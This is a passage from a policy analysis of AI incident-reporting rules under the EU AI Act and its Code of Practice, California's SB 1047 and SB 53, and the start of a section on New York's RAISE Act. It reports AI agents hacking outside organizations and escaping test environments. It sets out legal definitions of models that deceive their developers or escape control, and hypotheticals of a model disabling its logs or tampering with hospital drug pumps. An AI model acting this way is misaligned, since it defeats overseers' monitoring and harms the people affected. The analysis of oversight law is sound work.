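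There would be fewer notices than product launches, because all versions that a developer builds on one pre-training run count as one model. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. If a developer released a model in June 2025, trained it further and sold the result under a new name in November 2026, the 2027 deadline could still apply. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does, because they would need to know which pre-training run the new product came from.

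The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The main changes postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit material without consent (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The European Commission's consolidated text, which marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, shows no changes to Article 52, so the two-week deadline, the right to contest classification and the power to designate remain the same.

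The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, less than a month after these duties became enforceable. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests concerned safety, security, and companies' use of copyrighted training data, rather than missing notices.

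## The European Union's serious-incident reports and fines

After the two-week notice, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also track and document serious incidents under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act. It must report relevant information about them, together with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article sets no number of days and does not list what a report must contain. Most of that detail comes from the Code of Practice, which companies are free not to sign.

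The duty to track and document matters because evidence of how an incident developed is often scattered, and a company can easily lose or overwrite it before learning of the harm. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, the Commission therefore wants providers to collect this information continuously. A company with poor logs could report on time but have little information about how the incident developed.

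### What counts as a serious incident

Under the Act, an incident is serious if an AI system's failure, or another event involving the system, causes one of four outcomes "directly or indirectly", as the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
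- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to models. A system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, and it may belong to a company other than the model's developer. If a small firm builds a medical advice tool on a large developer's model and the tool's bad advice kills someone, the developer may have to report its model's role in the death.

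A single death is enough to make an incident serious. Disruption to infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible, so a cyberattack that blacks out a city for a day might not qualify on that ground, although it would qualify if it killed anyone. A violation of fundamental rights can count without any physical harm. For example, a model that rejects job applicants because of their ethnic origin could qualify.

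The word "indirectly" broadens the causal link. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write malware, the malware shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies during the delay. People made several decisions between the model's output and the death, but the model still contributed to it. The definition does not settle how much the model must have contributed. If the criminal could easily have written the malware without help, a developer might argue that its model made no difference. The Code leaves less room for this argument because it also requires a report when a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model helped to cause the harm.

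Some harm must have occurred before an incident has to be reported. The Code does not require a separate report for a near miss, which it defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The AI Office may still learn of one indirectly, because companies that sign the Code must give the office a report on each model's risks, and a near miss is one of the listed reasons for updating it. They have to update the report only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the near miss materially undermines their case for considering the risks acceptable.

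Developers have little official guidance on how to apply the definition to models. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers Article 73, a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring, and expressly excludes Article 55.

It is also uncertain whether the duty covers harm that a model causes while its developer is testing it. The Act exempts some research and development before a model reaches the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated how the rules apply to models that escape a test environment as an open question. But KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* notes that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks from developing their models. Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, refers to serious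 incidents caused by a model's development, and the Code's reporting commitment covers "the entire model lifecycle". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has also said that the rules cover models' life cycle, according to the news site Arab48.

These points make a decent case for requiring reports from testing, especially if the model is a new version of one already on sale, because the Commission would usually count the two as the same model. A developer testing an entirely new model would have a better argument for the exemption.

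### The Code's deadlines

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which independent experts drafted, sets a reporting deadline for each kind of harm.

| Result of the model's involvement | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
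| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Developers have five times as long to report a death as a disrupted power grid, so the deadlines do not track the severity of the harm. This is likely because officials can still do something about a failing grid or a spreading cyberattack. Three of the four deadlines match those Freshfields lists for high-risk systems under Article 73: two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other incidents.

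The five-day deadline has no such counterpart, and it raises a legal problem. A cybersecurity breach is not one of the Act's four outcomes, and under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any other interpretation. A developer whose weights were stolen could therefore argue that no serious incident had occurred until someone used them to do harm. The best counterargument is probably that stealing weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce is serious harm to property. A company that has signed the Code would also have trouble explaining why it ignored a deadline that expressly covers such breaches.

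All four deadlines start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If malware causes a death on May 3 and the developer learns only on June 20 that the attackers used its model, the initial report is due by June 30. The Code is unclear about whether the deadlines start when a company suspects involvement or when it confirms it. Starting them at reasonable suspicion makes more sense, because otherwise a company could delay its report by investigating slowly. The Code also allows late reports "in exceptional circumstances" without defining them.

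A company must look for incidents itself by checking sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It must also tell users, and companies that build on its model, about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

The initial report has to cover seven things:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
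- which model was involved
- what evidence there is of the model's involvement
- what the company has done or intends to do about it
- what, if anything, the company recommends that the authorities do

The final report adds a root-cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must also include related patterns from the company's monitoring, including near misses. Companies provide this information to the best of their knowledge and can note in an initial report that some of it is still missing.

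While an incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved, and the company must keep its records for at least five years. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the company can cover them in one set of reports, but the deadlines for the earliest incident still apply.

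The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file. The firm act legal cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. It also notes that the form has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

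### A theft of model weights from suspicion to final report

Suppose a company that has signed the Code loses the weights of its best model to an intruder in March 2027. This example counts calendar days because the Code uses "days" for incident reports but "business days" for some other deadlines.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | An intruder copies the weights |
| March 8 | An engineer notices unusual traffic from the storage servers |
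| March 10 | The security team finds that an outsider opened the files containing the weights |
| March 15 | Last day for the initial report, which the company files |
| March 17 | Investigators confirm that the intruder copied the files |
| April 12 | First update due |
| May 10 | Second update due |
| May 20 | The company completes its corrective measures |
| July 19 | Last day for the final report |

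The engineer's observation on March 8 probably does not start the five-day reporting period, because unusual traffic has many innocent explanations. The period starts with the discovery on March 10. The Code's definition of exfiltration covers unauthorized "access or transfer", so the company does not need proof that anyone copied the weights. If it waited for that proof and counted five days from March 17, it would report on March 22, a week after the March 15 deadline.

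In its initial report, the company could give March 1 as the probable start of the incident, name the model, describe the server logs and explain that it had cut off the outsider's access. It could also ask the authorities to warn hospitals and banks about possible attacks. The root-cause analysis, perhaps tracing the theft to a contractor's stolen password, could wait for a later report.

Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm "if possible" and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. In the example, the company replaces the stolen credentials, tightens access to its servers and assesses what someone could do with the model without its safeguards. It can then treat the incident as resolved on May 20, even though the thief still has a copy of the weights. The company therefore largely controls when the 60 days begin, although it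 has to keep sending updates until then.

If someone later used the stolen copy in a cyberattack that killed a person, the company would probably have to report again, within five days for the attack and ten for the death. Both periods would start when the company learned, or reasonably suspected, that the attackers had used its model. Finding out could take months, because the company would receive no logs from a copy running on a criminal's computers.

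### What signing the Code changes

Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, but the Code is not law. A signatory that reported a theft on the seventh day would have missed the Code's deadline and lost its easiest defense, which is that it followed the Code. To fine it under Article 55, however, the Commission would still have to show that it had reported with undue delay.

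Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by July 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines, and Meta had not signed.

A company outside the Code still has to report serious incidents, but it must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with the Code's. The Commission also warns that these companies may face more requests for information and access to their models. The Code's deadlines are therefore likely to influence what counts as undue delay even for Meta, which has not accepted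 them. If Meta took three weeks to report a theft of weights, it would not breach the Code's five-day deadline, but it would need to justify the delay.

### Powers and fines

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce both the two-week notice and the duty to report incidents through the AI Office. It can demand documents and other information, gain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct a breach or reduce a risk. At a press briefing on September 11, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a company with many European customers, losing access to the market could cost more than a fine.

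The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The 7% maximum mentioned in some news reports is for banned uses of AI.

The Commission can impose a fine only for an intentional or negligent breach. According to Mondaq, the same maximum fine applies to a company that ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation. A company that fails to report an incident therefore also risks a fine if it gives evasive answers when officials ask about it.

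Officials first have to learn that there is something to ask about. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels that the AI Office opened for outside information:

- Employees and contractors can send anonymous tips through a whistleblower tool.
- Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain if they suspect that the developer has broken the rules.
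- The general public has a complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers.

An engineer who knows of a hidden incident is therefore much better placed to report it than someone the model harmed. But Kodama and Chen note that the EU's rules against retaliation protect only employees whose contracts are governed by EU law, which would exclude many employees at the American developers' headquarters. Signatories of the Code promise not to retaliate against any employee who reports systemic risks to the authorities.

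The AI Office is also short of staff for this work. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. The study recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

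### How the Commission has used its powers

By early December 2026, the Commission had sent several requests for information but had fined no one under these provisions. The first requests probably went out on August 24, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq dates them to August 29. The safety and security questions extended to independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

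The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents they had disclosed over the summer, in which their models broke into other organizations' computers during tests. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that both companies had briefed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly. In October, the Commission asked for more details, including whether the incidents had affected organizations in the EU. It received the companies' replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek.

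On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. The sources suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. If so, the first proceedings would test Article 55's duty to assess and reduce risks, and might not settle how quickly a developer has to report an incident.

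The European Commission generally prefers to start with less formal methods, and calls its technical discussions with providers "a first tool of choice" for checking compliance. This approach suits an office with few staff and may encourage companies to be open about problems, but it depends on companies believing that penalties will follow if the discussions fail. Before enforcement began, a group of researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

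### Who investigates after a report

Neither the Act nor the Code requires an independent investigation of a serious incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, criticizes the EU system for this and for not requiring developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The brief recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and follow-up checks that companies have fixed the problems.

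The company whose model caused the harm also writes the root-cause analysis. This is a serious weakness because the company has an interest in blaming a contractor's mistake rather than the way it trained the model. Even an honest company may miss a cause that an outsider would find.

The Commission does not appear to have responded to GovAI directly. The nearest thing to a response is its statement, reported in etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), that it is building secure test environments so that it can examine advanced models itself and not rely only on providers' accounts. Arab48 also quotes Virkkunen as saying that the EU has sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. Virkkunen has a point, because the Act lets the Commission look into an incident by demanding a company's records and, if these are insufficient, evaluating the model.

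But the Commission can choose not to use these powers. If it does evaluate a model, its tests can show that the model is able to break out of a restricted environment, but they cannot reliably establish how it did so in a particular incident, which alarms the company's staff ignored, or whether the logs are complete. Mondaq describes powers to inspect premises and interview people, but these cover only AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, such as a chatbot that a developer has built on its own model, so they may not help if someone has stolen a model's weights from a server.

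An investigation also needs unaltered evidence. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. The Code's reporting commitment for general-purpose models has no such requirement. A developer could retrain a model the day after an incident, report the incident within the deadline and leave officials with no original version to examine. Requiring the developer to save a copy of the model before changing it would preserve the evidence without delaying an urgent fix. GovAI similarly recommends specifying which data developers must keep.

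## California: the vetoed SB 1047 and the enacted SB 53

California requires much less of developers than the EU does, although its legislature first tried to require more. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have regulated how companies train, test and release the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a much narrower bill, also by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026.

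### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million per 10^25 operations, $100 million would have paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost threshold would have been harder to reach than the compute threshold. At half that price, a developer could have used almost 2.9 × 10^26 operations without falling under the bill.

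Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to shut down the model and every copy under its control
- write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test the model and when it would shut it down
- make senior staff responsible for following the protocol
- publish the protocol, with redactions, and send the redacted version to the state's Attorney General, who could ask for the full one

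The protocol would have given the state some warning of a training run, because a developer's first filing would have shown that it was about to train a very large model. But the developer would not have had to report the run's size or dates. It could perhaps also have written one protocol for several models and started later runs without a new filing.

The bill would have required developers to assess, after training, whether a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing it or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis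 of an earlier draft, stressed that the bill did not create a licensing regime. That is correct, since no official would have had to approve a model, but a ban on releasing dangerous models goes well beyond notification.

Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. The 72 hours started when the developer learned of the incident or learned enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred, which is essentially the rule New York later adopted. An incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

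- the model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request
- someone stole, misused or gained unauthorized access to the model's weights, or the weights escaped or were released by accident
- technical or administrative controls failed critically
- someone used the model without authorization to cause or materially enable a critical harm

None of these required anyone to be hurt. A company that discovered a theft of weights on a Monday morning would have had to report it by Thursday morning if the theft clearly made a critical harm more likely.

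The bill also required an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to assess the harms the model might cause and the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and describe what the signing officer had read and tested. The first statement was due within 30 days of the model's release, or of its first use for anything beyond training, evaluation and compliance. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have sent the Attorney General a redacted copy of the audit report.

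SB 1047 would have required companies operating large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model and find out whether they intended to train one. The companies would have had to keep records for seven years in case the Attorney General asked for them. Unlike the federal proposal for cloud companies, the bill would not have required them to report these customers.

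### Fines based on the cost of training

The maximum fine for a developer was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, a run of 3 × 10^26 operations would cost $210 million, so the maximum fines would have been $21 million and $63 million.

The Attorney General could have collected these fines only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that hid a theft of weights could have argued that its silence harmed no one, so the Attorney General would have had trouble fining it for a late or missing report. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the developer to comply.

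This limit was a late addition. The July 2024 version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), allowed penalties of the same percentages for any violation of a developer's main duties from 2026 onward.

### The earlier drafts and perjury

The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 came closest to requiring notice of a training run. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the draft required a developer to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. If it could, it had to submit a certification under penalty of perjury, with its reasons, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. If it could not, it had to put safeguards in place before training and certify its compliance every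 year.

The weakness of this approach was that companies had to certify, before a model existed, what it would be unable to do. By July, the bill no longer required certification before training. It still required an annual certification of compliance under penalty of perjury, and another within 30 days of a model's release.

Opponents of SB 1047 emphasized its perjury clause. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes how Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail. This was misleading because perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have qualified.

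Wiener removed the perjury clause anyway in August 2024, along with the Frontier Model Division. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the certifications had become "statements of compliance", subject to existing law on giving false documents to a public agency. An executive who lied would still have taken a legal risk. The limit on fines that Wiener added at the same time probably weakened the reporting duty more than removing the perjury clause did.

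### The veto and the sponsors' answer

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. He wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do, but agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not criticize the incident reports or the signed statements.

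The bill's sponsors responded in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not raised these points while the legislature could still make changes. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Without the bill, he said, the public would have to rely on companies' unenforceable voluntary commitments. Economic Security California Action, one of the three sponsoring organizations, blamed the technology industry's influence. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) notes that Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Elon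 Musk had supported it.

Newsom's point about small models is reasonable, but it applies equally to SB 53, which he signed and which uses the same 10^26-operation threshold. The best defense of his position is Heim and Koessler's argument that a crude threshold should trigger only light duties.

### How SB 53 became narrower

After the veto, Newsom convened the working group that produced the California report on frontier AI policy in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations. Legislators then cut the bill further to satisfy opponents. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists the changes. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and limited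 some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm.

Newsom has since signed two laws that create a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Anthropic supported SB 53, but some opponents still objected after the cuts. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, wrote that the bill would make developers spend time and resources preparing for hypothetical risks instead of addressing actual harms, according to the Los Angeles Times. This criticism fits the safety frameworks that large developers must publish better than it fits the incident reports, most of which are due only after someone has been harmed.

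### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer has to report an incident only if it fits one of four definitions in the act, whose text AGORA has archived.

| Kind of incident | Definition | Must someone be injured or killed? |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury | Yes |
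| Catastrophic harm | Harm results from the materialization of a catastrophic risk | Not necessarily; property damage can be enough |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Deception of the developer | A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

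The definition of catastrophic risk matters for two of the four kinds. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
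- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The act excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. If a rogue model reduced a company's market value by $5 billion but caused only $200 million in property damage and injured nobody, the incident would probably not count as catastrophic harm.

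SB 53 sets a much lower reporting threshold for injury than for property damage. If thieves use stolen weights to injure one person slightly, the developer has to report the incident, because any bodily injury is enough. If they do $900 million of damage without injuring anyone, the developer probably does not have to report it. In the previous section's example of an intruder copying a model's weights, a company that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report. Under SB 53, it would have no duty to report until the theft led to an injury, a death or catastrophic property damage. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft clearly increased the risk of a critical harm.

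The act's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" slightly more broadly, to include compromised weights that lead to any property damage. The legislature may have forgotten to narrow this definition when it narrowed the other.

Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before any harm has occurred, but the conditions are strict. Suppose a model writing code for its developer secretly turns off the logs that record its actions. The developer would have to report this if the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless it happened in a test designed to find out whether the model would turn off its logs. A test of something else, such as the model's hacking skills, would not obviously fall under this exception. The deception must also be aimed at the developer, so a model that deceived only a customer would not count.

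CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that advocates of stricter regulation wanted a lower threshold, so that the law would cover incidents like the summer's hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Newsom's order asked state agencies how to lower it, and the recommendations he published in November include broader incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

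### Deadlines and recipients

Frontier developers of any size have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must also give a separate warning within 24 hours, which they can send to any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, depending on the nature of the incident.

Suppose a developer loses control of a model, and on June 1 the model interferes with a hospital's drug pumps and injures a patient. At 9 a.m. on June 4, the developer discovers what happened and finds that the model still has access to the pumps. The developer has until 9 a.m. on June 5 to warn an authority such as the police, and until June 19 to report to Cal OES. If the developer had already cut off the model's access and no one else was in danger, only the June 19 deadline would apply.

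The 24-hour rule has a serious gap, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If the model had gained access to the pumps but not yet injured anyone, the loss of control would not qualify, however great the danger. The act would require a warning only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way described above. A rule about imminent danger should not depend on someone having been hurt first, even if other laws might require a warning and most companies would presumably call the hospital anyway.

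The report needs only the four items described in the first section, such as the date and a short statement of what happened. The section of the state's code reproduced by Counsel Stack does not specifically require the developer to explain the cause or say what it has done to prevent a repeat. The developer may amend its report if it learns more but does not have to, whereas signatories of the EU's Code must send updates every four weeks until an incident is resolved.

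### What Cal OES does with the reports

Developers file their incident reports through an online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that members of the public can use it too. Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer but may choose whether to review reports from the public. A hospital that suspected a model of interfering with its pumps could therefore report this itself, but Cal OES would not have to review the report.

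Cal OES and the Attorney General can pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. If a report is vague, officials can ask for more information, but SB 53 does not require the developer to provide it. The act also does not give Cal OES power to inspect a model or order a developer to fix a problem.

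In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that the sorting of incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also argue that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Summaries of internal risk, and no notice before training

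SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing, and the act does not require Cal OES to approve it. The act does not list what a summary must contain, so a developer may not have to name the model or say how much compute its training used.

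An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Sending them only to Cal OES may encourage companies to be more candid, but outside researchers cannot check the quality of the assessments.

Because SB 53 requires no notice before training, the state may learn of a new model very late. Suppose a large developer starts a run in January, finishes in April, uses the model internally from May and releases it in October. The state may first learn of the model from a summary of internal risk in the summer, if the company has assessed the model by then, or otherwise from the public report due at release. A smaller frontier developer does not have to send summaries, so the state might not learn of its model until October. If the companies planned to sell these models in the EU, they would have to notify the European Commission around the start of training.

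### Confidentiality and the annual report

The exemption from the state's public records law covers internal-risk summaries as well as incident reports. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This makes sense while a vulnerability remains unfixed, but the exemption has no end date.

The public will instead have to rely on Cal OES's anonymized annual report to the legislature and the governor. The state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report as due on January 1, 2027 and shows none filed yet.

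So few companies train frontier models that anonymity will be difficult to preserve. If Cal OES reports one deception incident at a company with a popular chatbot, readers will be able to narrow it down to a few companies. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may publish little more than a count of incidents, and a count of zero could mean either that no reportable incidents occurred or that developers didn't report them.

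### Substituting a federal standard

SB 53 allows a developer to follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's, if Cal OES has designated that standard by regulation. The standard can be a law, a regulation or a guidance document. It must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its requirements for incident reports must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the standard no longer meets these conditions.

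The developer must declare to Cal OES that it intends to use the federal standard. After that, meeting the standard counts as complying with California's reporting rules, and failing to meet it violates California law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a company that chose it.

This arrangement would spare companies from reporting the same incident twice. But the federal standard does not have to require any report to California. If a developer reported only to the federal government, Cal OES would depend on federal officials to share the reports and might have little to put in its annual report. The reporting rule the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would probably not have qualified, because it had no separate deadline for incidents.

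SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could end California's reporting duties without replacing them with equivalent ones.

### Who can be fined

Only large frontier developers face the act's civil penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies if they fail to report an incident, fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited false statement or break their own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it.

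A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million a year. SB 1047 would have allowed a $21 million fine for a first violation involving the $210 million training run in the earlier example, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 allows much smaller fines but does not require proof of harm, which makes it better suited to punishing a failure to report. It does not require an annual signed statement of compliance, so no executive has to vouch personally that the company has reported everything.

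Some of the "smaller" frontier developers, which have the same duty to report but do not face this fine, may still be large. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a model using more than 10^26 operations and still have almost no revenue because it has not released a product. It would then be exempt from the fine while the public knows very little about its model.

The Attorney General might still be able to sue such a company under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Failing to report under SB 53 is arguably an unlawful practice, and the act does not displace other laws. The company could respond that the legislature deliberately limited penalties to large developers.

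California has already used its Unfair Competition Law against a large developer. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under that law in November 2026 over the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the state also alleges a public nuisance. Neither account mentions a claim that OpenAI failed to file a report under SB 53.

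### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect and concerned a safety framework rather than an incident report. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception, sabotage and similar behavior in such a model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

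OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, which its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

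OpenAI's reply shows a weakness in a law that lets companies write their own safety rules, because a company can also claim to know best what its rules mean. But the Midas Project could at least base its case on documents that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish. If a developer failed to report a critical safety incident, outsiders would have no public document to compare with its conduct. They would probably find out only if an employee reported it or a victim traced the harm to the model.

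## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. They use California's four kinds of critical safety incident but give developers 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, to report one. Unlike California, they also require large frontier developers to register with the state.

### What New York changed before the law took effect

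New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq. The December version was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, on March 19, so it seems to have been formally in force for about a week before the amendment postponed the effective date to 2027.

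The two versions differ a lot.

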